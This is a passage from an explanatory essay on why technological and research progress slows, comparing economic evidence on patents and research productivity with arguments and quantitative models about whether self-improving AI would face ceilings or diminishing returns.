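All three measures rose. Earlier economists had found a fall in patents per dollar, and Fort and colleagues found the same among companies listed on the stock market. But listed companies' share of American patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period. Manufacturers' share fell even faster, from more than 70% to 30%, as the share from companies in software, business services and wholesaling grew. Studies of large manufacturers therefore miss much of the growth in patenting.

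Growth weakened for reasons that patents don't explain. After allowing for patents and for each firm's size and age, Fort and colleagues found that growth in sales per worker rose until the early 1990s, then fell steadily to near its late-1970s level. Their breakdown of total sales shows a similar change. Between 1982 and 1987, the sales of patenting firms grew by about 12%, of which patents predicted 4 points, employment 1 and everything else 8 (the figures are rounded). Between 2012 and 2017, their sales grew by 6%, with patents predicting 2 points and employment 5, while everything else reduced growth by 1 point.

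It is still unclear what "everything else" consists of. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may now spread less easily between firms, perhaps because dominant companies have become better at excluding rivals. American firms have also moved much of their manufacturing abroad, and the Census records count only sales by establishments in the United States. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* also points to slower labour force growth, which has reduced the number of start-ups, and to large companies using political connections to protect themselves.

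An essay in Asterisk attributes the slowdown in productivity growth to markets that no longer reward the best firms. It cites research showing that individual American firms have improved their productivity about as fast as before, while the less productive ones have gained market share. Suppose two firms employ equal numbers of people, and one produces 100 units per worker and the other 200, for an average of 150. If both improve by 10%, to 110 and 220, but the better firm's share of the workers falls to 40%, the average rises only to 154. Average productivity has then grown by less than 3%, even though technology improved by 10% at both firms.

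This is closest to shrinking demand, because an inventor earns less from an idea that can't win customers from an established rival. But the customers may want the improvement as much as ever. Fishing out, a ceiling and design complexity are different causes.

### The trouble with counting patents

The obvious objection is that patents are a poor measure of ideas. Clancy notes in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?* that IBM received more patents than any other company for many years, though few people would have called it the most innovative company in America, and that many important inventions never had a patent. The share of ideas that companies patent can also change. If they used to patent 40% of their ideas and now patent 60%, patents per research dollar would rise 1.5-fold, as they did in these data, even if the number of ideas per dollar stayed the same.

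Fort and colleagues respond in several ways, including by repeating the analysis with two measures of patent quality. One is the number of times other companies' patents cite a patent within five years. The other is the number of breakthroughs, which are patents whose text differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. Asterisk lists the elevator, the telephone and frozen food among the inventions that score highly on this measure. Citations and breakthroughs per research dollar both ended the period higher than they started, though breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom and then fell a long way.

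They also looked for a decline in patenting common to all firms, after allowing for each firm's research, and found a clear one in only two of 18 versions of the calculation. But one of those two compares the number of patents with research spending, the most conventional pair of measures, so the result is a little less reassuring than the count suggests.

Fort and colleagues' best answer is that the link between patents and growth became stronger, when it should have weakened if companies had started to patent worse ideas. This is good evidence that patents haven't become worthless to their owners, but weaker evidence about the economy, because a patent can raise a company's sales by keeping competitors out. The results are also only correlations, so a firm that is growing for other reasons may file more patents. They acknowledge in a footnote that unpatented ideas might matter more for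 growth and might be getting harder to find.

Other measures suggest instead that patent quality has fallen. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research, includes a study of 2.9 million American patents from 1977 to 2005 which found that the average patent had become less disruptive, meaning that later inventors were less likely to cite it without also citing the older work it built on. Conversable Economist's *Why arent more patents leading to more productivity* (2024) describes research that found fewer "creative" patents and many more derivative ones. A creative patent was associated with about 25% more research spending than a derivative one, so a shift towards derivative patents would by itself raise the number of patents per dollar of research. The economist Jane Olmstead-Rumsey found that quality fell most among firms trying to catch up with market leaders,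 according to the Minneapolis Fed's *When the disrupters lose their drive*.

Some evidence supporting Fort and colleagues doesn't depend on counting patents. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) compares research spending directly with productivity in American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that the return on an extra dollar of research rose sharply. It also concludes that research results now become obsolete faster because rivals overtake them sooner. That could explain why growth is slow even though research is productive. If a company's new process raises its productivity by 5%, but 4 points of that only replace an advantage it has lost, its net gain is 1 point.

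The two sides also define the question differently: Bloom and colleagues ask how much percentage growth a researcher produces, while Fort and colleagues mostly ask how many new ideas a dollar buys. Suppose an economy has 1,000 ideas and adds 50 a year, so its stock grows by 5%. Decades later it spends three times as much on research and each dollar buys 1.5 times as many ideas, so it adds 225 a year. If the stock has reached 4,500, it is still growing by 5%. Ideas have become easier to find by Fort and colleagues' definition, but research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it has fallen by two-thirds, because three times the spending produces the same growth rate. Fort and colleagues report that the total stock of patents did grow faster over the period, with large swings. To keep Bloom and colleagues' measure constant, the stock's growth rate would have had to rise nearly threefold,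 about as much as research spending did.

Fort and colleagues have therefore weakened the case that fishing out explains slow growth in the economy as a whole, where many steps separate an idea from a rise in output. Their results are less relevant to individual technologies. Corn is an intermediate case, because yields depend on farmers planting the new seed as well as on breeders producing it. Bloom and colleagues measured progress in computer chips by counting transistors, and weak competition or slow adoption is a poor explanation for why each doubling of that count takes 18 times as many researchers as it once did.

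## How mixing up the causes distorts arguments about superhuman AI

Both sides of the debate about superhuman AI often cite the same evidence, such as the falling productivity of research on computer chips. Sceptics expect a superhuman designer to face the same obstacles as human designers. Optimists blame the slowdown on human limitations and expect better researchers to end it. Each side is right about some causes of slowing progress but wrong to apply its view to all of them.

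### The sceptical argument

In its simplest form, the sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In mature fields, each advance takes more effort than the last.
2. The cause lies in the world and not in the designers.
3. A superhuman designer would therefore gain little.

The evidence supports the first premise for most technologies economists have studied. The second premise is fully true only of hard ceilings. For example, making ammonia from nitrogen and water takes at least 18.6 gigajoules of energy per tonne, and no designer can lower that minimum.

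The other causes depend partly on people. Physics limits how far one kind of design can improve, but people chose the design. How easy an idea is to find depends on who is looking for it. Engineers decide, within physical limits, how heavily a machine's parts depend on one another. Shrinking demand depends on buyers, but a designer who can't change what they want may still make an improvement cheap enough for them to buy.

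The conclusion also assumes that little room for improvement remains, a premise that is easy to leave out. The existence of a limit is a weak argument without an estimate of how far away the limit is. Thermodynamics limits both ammonia plants and solar cells, but the best gas-fed plants can cut their energy use by at most a third, while solar cells could in principle more than triple their output.

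Walsh, who doubts that machine intelligence will run away exponentially, argues separately from diminishing returns, from physical limits and from the difficulty of certain computations. These arguments against acceleration don't rule out superhuman AI, and in 2016 Walsh himself expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years.

### Moore's law in Thorstad's argument

Thorstad, who holds that fishing out belongs to "problems, not agents", defends a more careful version of the sceptical case. He gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly leave human intelligence far behind:

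- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
- Physical laws and finite resources get in the way.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

He uses Moore's law to support the second, fourth and fifth of these. A slowdown can have several causes, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But harder ideas and physical limits affected chips at different times, and they lead to very different forecasts.

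Thorstad cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014 as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. He cites overheating circuits, factories that cost billions of dollars and transistors only about ten atoms wide as evidence of physical constraints. But the size of atoms can't explain the early part of the fall. Research productivity was already falling by Bloom and colleagues' measure in the late 1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 2.6 micrometres, or roughly 10,000 atoms, across. The cost of a factory is an economic constraint rather than a physical one, and it stops progress only if buyers won't pay enough for better chips to cover it.

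Suppose AI systems multiplied the research effort on chips by another factor of 18. If the only obstacle were that new ideas are getting harder to find, the past relationship between research effort and density would hold for another 43 years and make chips about three million times as dense. A flat chip can't be that dense, because each transistor would have to be less than a hundredth of an atom wide. Even transistors one atom wide would raise density only a hundredfold, which would take about 13 years at the historical rate. The extra research would therefore help enormously if harder ideas are the obstacle, but would soon stop helping if the obstacle is the size of atoms. This limit applies to flat chips, and to go further designers would have to stack transistors in layers or compute in some other way.

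Thorstad's bottleneck argument also rests on a ceiling of that kind. He calls it an "unalterable mathematical fact" that an algorithm can run no faster than its slowest component. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit but not the rest, a task that took 100 seconds still takes at least 10. The arithmetic is right for that algorithm, but a different algorithm may not need the slow step. OpenAI's faster way of multiplying matrices came from this kind of change in approach.

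### Drug approvals as evidence of harder ideas

Thorstad's other main example is the falling number of new drugs per billion dollars of research. He takes the figures from the 2012 paper on Eroom's law, but Scannell and his co-authors ranked the growing difficulty of finding ideas below four main causes of the decline: competition from good existing drugs, stricter regulation, wasteful spending and too much faith in mass screening.

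The drug figures are poor evidence about AI, even if Scannell and his co-authors ranked harder ideas too low among the causes. An AI company can try a new training method without first proving to a regulator that it works. Cheap old drugs reduce what a new one can earn, whereas a company that improves its own AI researchers benefits directly. A better researcher might also avoid wasteful spending and poor choices of drug candidates. Only harder ideas, the explanation that Scannell and his co-authors ranked lowest, clearly supports Thorstad's point.

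### Exponential inputs and linear outputs

For his fifth reason, Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues. They found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

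Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 400 points each decade, its Elo rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and says nobody has yet offered a plausible one. Two candidates are the odds of winning a game and METR's time horizon for software tasks. But intelligence has no agreed unit, so neither measure shows that intelligence itself grows exponentially, nor do Elo ratings show that it grows linearly.

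### The burden of proof

Thorstad could accept most of these objections and keep his conclusion, because he claims only that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not produced strong enough evidence for it, not that it is impossible. They need strong evidence because they predict very fast growth. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years, and most of the predictions he criticises are even faster.

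Thorstad also thinks the cause of a slowdown matters little. He argues that explaining slow performance growth only by the increasing difficulty of each improvement would "merely relocate the problem, not solve it".

That is fair as long as conditions stay the same. A field that has been slowing for decades will probably go on slowing, whatever the reason. But the debate about self-improving AI is about what happens when the number or ability of researchers rises steeply, and then the forecast depends on why the field slowed. A budget 16 times as large would barely improve a machine near its physical limit, but it would greatly improve one that had stalled because its owners lost interest.

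In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers thinks people who doubt an intelligence explosion should say which obstacle would prevent it, and people who expect one should argue that no such obstacle exists.

In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author reply to recent sceptics by distinguishing a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for AI safety. This limits what Thorstad's argument can show even if it succeeds, because good reasons to doubt that AI will become a thousand times as intelligent as people are not good reasons to doubt that it will become several times better at research.

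### The optimistic argument and the proportionality thesis

The opposite argument has a similar form:

1. Progress in mature fields slows because human researchers think slowly, forget things and can master only a subject or two.
2. A superhuman AI system would not have these weaknesses.
3. Its progress would therefore not slow.

The first premise describes the burden of knowledge well, and part of fishing out. It isn't true of the energy needed to make ammonia or the season a plant breeder has to wait for a crop.

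Hardly anyone defends the argument in this bare form. Chalmers develops a more careful one from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself, and so on. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

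If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting system. Chalmers accepts that returns might diminish instead, so that a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. He calls this diminishing returns, but it amounts to a ceiling, and returns can diminish without one. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, each being 10% divided by the generation number, intelligence eventually passes any level, but a hundredfold rise takes about 60 billion billion generations.

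Chalmers argues persuasively that it would be surprising if evolution, which was not aiming for the highest possible intelligence, had happened to stop just short of it. His argument addresses only one possible cause of a slowdown, a ceiling on intelligence. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* notes that progress could slow long before reaching those limits, because of diminishing returns or regulation.

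His evidence against diminishing returns is much weaker. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and suggests that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, where the average person would have designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy ideas were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing such machines, so intelligence and design ability don't always rise together. Walsh makes the related point that an AI system can learn to do a task well without being any good at improving its own learning method.

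Chalmers also considers that AI designers might get stuck at a point where every small change makes the system worse. He suggests that they could look for a promising but very different design and leap to it. This is a good answer to design complexity, in which small changes fail because they disturb other parts. Solar engineers made such a leap when they moved from cells with one junction to cells with two. But a designer who leaps has to judge a system that nobody has built, and may need to build it to find out how well it works.

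Even if the proportionality thesis is true, progress might not be fast. The thesis concerns what an AI system can design, and Chalmers counts shortages of energy or money as separate obstacles that might stop the system from using that ability. He also points out that the ability that improves itself may not be the one people care about. For example, an AI system might keep getting better at programming while medicine still had to wait for clinical trials.

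### Bostrom's recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined all the obstacles into a single quantity in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this weighted effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. It is the inverse of research productivity, except that it measures absolute rather than percentage gains.

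The equation is true by definition and, like research productivity, does not explain why a slowdown happens. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises what Bostrom expects for different ways of increasing intelligence. A selection of these shows that the word covers many causes.

| Way of increasing intelligence | Bostrom's view of recalcitrance | Main obstacle |
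|---|---|---|
| Better public health and diet | Rises steeply | Diminishing returns |
| Genetic enhancement | Falls as methods improve, then rises | Diminishing returns, and the time people take to grow up |
| The internet | Moderate, but likely to rise | Easy improvements run out |
| Computer copies of human brains | Probably falls once the first one works, rises later | Diminishing returns, and possibly regulation |
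| AI algorithms | Could be very low | Perhaps one missing insight |
| AI hardware | Could be low | The cost of buying more machines |

These obstacles respond to different remedies. If recalcitrance has doubled because of a new regulation, repealing the regulation will halve it. If it has doubled because the easy ideas are gone, a better searcher may lower it for a while. If the system is nearing a hard ceiling, recalcitrance will keep rising towards infinity. Someone who knows only that it has doubled can't tell which of these to expect.

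Bostrom concludes that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI within minutes to years, partly because he expects AI to become easier to improve. *Superintelligence 6* finds the argument unconvincing. A comment on it notes that Bostrom's sources of easy progress, such as reading the whole internet or buying more hardware, don't require human-level intelligence, so developers would probably have used them before AI reached that level. Today's AI companies have done both on a vast scale.

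Bostrom used Moore's law to estimate how fast recalcitrance might fall. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while effort stays constant, each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance halves. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, and he concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

That conclusion is wrong for the chips themselves. Bostrom defines recalcitrance in absolute terms, and in those terms chip research became far more productive, as DeLong pointed out. Allowing for the 18-fold rise in effort reduces the fall in recalcitrance between 1971 and 2014 from three-million-fold to about 165,000-fold, which hardly weakens Bostrom's case.

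Thorstad's better objection is that the number of transistors doesn't measure intelligence. If every doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, then Moore's law delivered steady absolute gains for 18 times the effort, and recalcitrance rose 18-fold. The same history of chips could therefore mean either a huge fall in recalcitrance or a substantial rise, depending on how intelligence increases with the number of transistors, which nobody knows.

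### Limits on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects both extremes. He doesn't expect a superhuman AI to transform the world in days, and he doesn't accept that it would add little. Instead he asks how much greater intelligence helps with a given task and lists five things that limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
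- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic. If a small error grows tenfold every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only three days.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
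- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

This list is a big improvement on a single quantity, but it has no separate place for ideas that get harder to find or for improvements that buyers don't want. Amodei also mixes up causes when he cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as good technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fear, since regulation alone doesn't explain why Concorde had no successor.

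Amodei distinguishes between the short run and the long run. Biologists who must wait for animal experiments today might develop a way to learn the same things from cells in a dish. He expects physical laws to stay absolute, but thinks intelligence will find more and more ways around the other limits.

His main prediction is that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. It rests on the claim that a small number of discoveries, mostly new tools and techniques, drive much of the field, and that cleverer researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. He offers three pieces of evidence:

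- The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system called CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- Successful projects often begin with little money.

Amodei's CRISPR example is the most convincing, because the missing step seems to have been mainly an idea. But it is only one case, and biologists might also have lacked the tools or background knowledge to use the idea sooner. Repeated success by the same scientist is harder to interpret, because a scientist who makes one big discovery then gets more money and better students. Amodei also chose his examples from discoveries that worked, and many clever people may have had cheap projects that failed.

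Amodei rightly points out that much better drugs would shorten clinical trials, which people often treat as a fixed delay. Many trials are large because the drugs barely work. A trial that needs 1,600 patients in each group to detect a small improvement would need only 16 if the improvement were ten times as large, though rare side effects would still take many patients to find. Even so, Amodei doubts that anyone could fit a century of biology into one year, because some experiments depend on the results of others.

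Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, a discussion of the essay, asks how anyone could be confident that AI couldn't speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks, when it would put far more intellectual work into them than civilisation ever has. The question is fair for slow experiments and bad laws, but less so for physical limits such as the speed of light.

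The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise many of the same limits in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, but expect them to last for decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them, and they expect adoption to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of electricity, which brought factories little benefit for almost 40 years after the first power stations, until owners reorganised their buildings and work around electric motors. The delay came from design complexity outside the machine, because a better motor was of little use until people had changed everything connected to it.

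Slow adoption delays the benefits of an invention, but it doesn't limit what an AI system can invent. Separately, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can far surpass people in only a few real tasks, as it has in chess, because in many others chance causes most of the errors and trained people already do about as well as anyone could. Their claim that people are already near the limit needs separate evidence for each task. In mathematics, the proofs of autumn 2026 showed that people had been far from any limit.

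The disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how quickly change will happen. He expects AI to find ways round human and practical limits within years. Those who disagree with him expect people and institutions to change at roughly the pace they always have. The history of electricity supports the slower estimate, but factory owners in 1900 had to work out the new layouts themselves, whereas AI might help people work out how to use it.

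### Small advantages in a contest

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen attacks a different step in the sceptical argument, the inference from diminishing returns to small consequences. As Gwern sets it out, the argument is that most tasks that matter become much harder as they get bigger, so a more intelligent system can solve only slightly bigger ones. Solving these brings only slightly bigger rewards, which make little difference in the long run.

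The argument comes partly from the writer Ramez Naam, who supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. On that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that made it could design only a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70% of the AI's own intelligence. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam's argument also assumes that the AI can never get more computers.

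Gwern's main reply is that small advantages can be decisive in a contest. He compares the peak rating of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, 2882, with that of Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016, at 3358. The Elo formula gives the program's expected share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94

If the program wins 94% of single games and there are no draws, it wins about 99.8% of five-game matches. Even a much smaller advantage makes winning almost certain if the match is long enough. A player who wins 55% of games wins 59% of five-game matches, 84% of 101-game matches and 99.9% of 1,001-game matches.

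He also compares people with cats. People have about 113 times as many brain cells, and although by some measures they may be far less than 113 times as clever, they decide what happens to cats.

This reply is strong where the reward depends on beating someone, as it does in war, finance and many markets. It is much weaker where the obstacle is physical. An ammonia plant that uses 1% less energy than its rivals may win every customer, but the world still saves only 1% of the energy. Even in a contest, the reply holds only if more skill can change the result. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, and superhuman intelligence would not help either of them. Diminishing returns therefore offer some reassurance to people who worry that AI will transform physics overnight, but much less to people who worry that it will outcompete them.

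### Ceilings on the wrong measure

A ceiling can be real and still have little to do with the question. Physics limits the efficiency of any engine that turns heat into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of surroundings / temperature of heat source)

With a heat source at 2,000 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, the efficiency limit is 85%. If a car's engine is now 40% efficient, no engineer can make it much more than twice as efficient. But designers can much more than double the distance people travel on a litre of fuel. Four people sharing a car travel almost four times as far per litre as one person driving alone, and a car that needs half as much energy to move doubles the figure again. If the trip is for a meeting, a video call removes most of the need for fuel.

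The AI researcher François Chollet describes intelligence as a ratio with an upper bound. In remarks quoted by Asia Times, he compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. He may be right that there is a limit to how efficiently a mind can turn experience into skill. Suppose a person needs 100 examples to learn something and the best possible learner needs 50. The person's efficiency could then only double. But a machine with the same efficiency as the person that processes examples 1,000 times as fast would learn 1,000 times as much in a year wherever examples are plentiful. Chollet acknowledges that machines will have advantages besides intelligence, including speed.

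Arguments from computational complexity often make the same mistake, treating a limit on perfect answers as a limit on useful ones. No known method can always find the shortest route through a large number of cities in a reasonable time. Yet Gwern cites a route through 1,904,711 cities that mathematicians had shown by 2007 to be within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. A delivery company would gain almost nothing by replacing such a route with the perfect one. The Unique Games Conjecture, if true, would limit how well any efficient method can approximate the answers to some problems, but it concerns the hardest cases, which may be unlike the ones that companies and scientists need to solve.

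Optimists can make the reverse mistake and assume that room for improvement on one measure means there is room on another. The AI proofs of 2026, for example, are weak evidence about how much faster AI could develop a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because researchers have to test the drug in patients whose condition changes over years.

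## Models of AI self-improvement that separate ceilings from diminishing returns

Bostrom's "recalcitrance" variable combines every obstacle to progress into one number. Newer models of self-improving AI have separate terms for a ceiling and for ideas getting harder to find, so a forecaster can change one without changing the other. In these models, progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find.

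### The returns parameter

The models start from the idea production function:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software and S is research effort. As before, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β how fast further progress gets harder. When people do the research, S depends on how many of them a company hires. When AI systems do all of it, S depends on A. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the simplest case. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. S is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes, with a different constant c:

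growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Better software now enlarges the research workforce, which raises growth, but it also leaves harder ideas to find, which lowers growth. The returns parameter, r, is λ divided by β. Each improvement speeds up the next if r is above 1, and progress slows if r is below 1.

The table shows what happens when software becomes a thousand times better. The assumptions are that λ is 1 and that software initially improves at a rate that would double its quality in a year.

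| β | r | Fall in research productivity | Final growth rate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 126-fold | 8 times faster than at the start | 4 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,000-fold | Same as at the start | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 7,900-fold | 8 times slower than at the start | 33 years |

No row of the table includes a ceiling. With β at 1.3, progress keeps slowing, but software eventually passes any given level. With β at 0.7, research productivity falls 126-fold, far more than it did for computer chips, but progress still accelerates because the workforce grows 1,000-fold. Thorstad is right that a slow decline in productivity becomes severe when it compounds, but in this model the growth of the workforce compounds too.

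AI research has used up some easy ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data quantity. Whether progress slows as a result depends on how quickly research effort grows.

An r above 1 leads to runaway progress only if the technology supplies its own researchers. Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips, with a β of 0.2 and λ at 1, give an r of 5. Chip progress never ran away, because companies had to hire and pay the engineers, and better chips didn't supply more of them.

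The same problem arises if AI systems do only part of the research. Suppose people still do so much of it that doubling the AI workforce raises total research effort by only 41%. Effort is then proportional to the square root of A, and growth is proportional to A^(0.5λ − β). If λ is 1 and β is 0.7, progress slows as software improves, even though r is still 1.4.

Conversely, an r below 1 doesn't rule out a long burst of fast progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI agents produced about 500,000 tokens each on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours. If expert-level AI systems cost about as much to run as today's, the company could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading AI companies employ only thousands.

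Suppose full automation multiplies research effort by 1,000, with λ = 0.4 and r = 0.77. Growth jumps to 16 times its old rate and then fades, but it stays above the old rate until software is ten billion times better. A ceiling could easily stop progress before diminishing returns bring growth back to its old rate.

### The ceiling in Epoch AI's model

With β at 0.7, the equation makes software infinitely good after 4.8 years, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because AI will reach computational and physical limits. A separate term for the ceiling makes these limits explicit.

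The research organisation Epoch AI included one in *GATE* (2025), a model of how investment in AI affects the economy. With A for the efficiency of software, A₀ for its starting value and A_max for the ceiling, the equation is:

growth rate of A = (growth rate without a ceiling) × (log A_max − log A) / (log A_max − log A₀)

The fraction is the share of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, that remain before the ceiling, so it falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting level, a hundredfold improvement covers two of the four orders of magnitude and halves the growth rate. In a logistic equation, the same improvement would lower the growth rate by only 1%, because software would be at 1% of its maximum.

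The next table adds this ceiling to the example with λ = 1. Each figure is the growth rate as a multiple of its starting value.

| r and ceiling | Software 10 times better | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.4, no ceiling | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| r = 1.4, ceiling at 10^13 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| r = 1.4, ceiling at 10^4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| r = 0.77, no ceiling | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
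| r = 0.77, ceiling at 10^13 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| r = 0.77, ceiling at 10^4 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |

In these examples, progress speeds up at first if r is above 1, and it ends at the ceiling. The existence of a ceiling therefore doesn't imply that progress will slow soon, and predicting how far progress will go requires an estimate of the ceiling, not just evidence that r is above 1.

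The effects of a ceiling and diminishing returns are harder to separate when r is only just above 1. With r at 1.05 and a ceiling at 10^4, growth slows from the start because the ceiling term shrinks faster than the workforce's advantage grows. This happens because the formula uses logarithms; a logistic term would let progress accelerate until software was much closer to the ceiling.

The default limits in *GATE* are:

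| Quantity | Start of 2025 | Default ceiling | Range users can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1 | 10^4 | 50 to 10^8 |
| Calculations a year per dollar of hardware | 10^18 | 10^23 | 10^21 to 10^25 |
| Calculations a year, worldwide | – | 2 × 10^38 | 8.6 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^41 |

Epoch AI calls the software ceiling "highly speculative", and the explanation accompanying the table gives it as 10^5 rather than 10^4. Three rough arguments support it, and they disagree widely:

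- A theoretical minimum for learning to classify a standard set of images is about 10^11 calculations. One of the best systems used 4 × 10^21, which suggests room for ten orders of magnitude.
- A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 calculations in its first 30 years. An earlier forecast put the training of an AI system with human-level general ability at 10^36, which suggests room for 12.
- Software efficiency has improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks another four are more likely than not.

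The default is closest to the historical figure, which is a forecast that a trend will last about as long again as it already has, not a calculated limit. That figure is a ceiling only for deep learning, the current way of building AI, just as the hardware figure is a ceiling only for the current type of chip. The hardware figure also assumes that electricity will cost a tenth of what it does now, so it depends on prices as well as physics.

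### Forethought's estimates of headroom

Forethought tried to estimate limits that would hold more generally. It measured progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company can double its effective compute by using twice as many chips or finding a training method that needs half as many calculations.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain in effective compute |
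|---|---|
| Better software | About 10^13 (range 10^9 to 10^17) |
| More efficient chips of the current type | About 200-fold |
| More efficient chips of any type that erases information | About 10^6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 10^5 |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | About 10^14 |

For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10^5 to 10^6 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, which was barely coherent. A 10^13-fold improvement in software would amount to more than two further leaps of that size, and the improvement in the default version of Epoch AI's model to less than one.

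Forethought's software estimate starts with human learning, which it puts at 10^24 calculations over a lifetime, as Epoch AI does. Before GPT-6 existed, Forethought guessed that training it would take 10^29, so matching the brain's efficiency would bring a gain of five orders of magnitude. It argues that software could become more efficient than the brain because people spend little of their lives on focused study, their learning material could be much better, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought allows another four to 12 orders of magnitude for this, which gives a total range of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13.

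Most of that total comes from the step with the least evidence. Even the comparison with people is uncertain, because nobody knows how many computer calculations equal the work of a brain, and a baby's brain begins with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The range seems to show that nobody has found a nearby ceiling on software, which is weaker than showing that the ceiling is far away.

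The estimate for chips has a firmer basis in physics. A memory cell holds one bit of information by being in one of two states. To erase the bit, a computer sets the cell to zero whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the lost disorder has to reappear elsewhere, and it leaves the computer as heat. Landauer's limit is the smallest amount of energy this can take:

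energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the limit is roughly 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

Cooling the computer doesn't get round this. At 30 kelvin each erasure takes a tenth as much energy, but a perfect refrigerator would use the other nine tenths to move the heat out into a room at 300 kelvin, so the total is the same.

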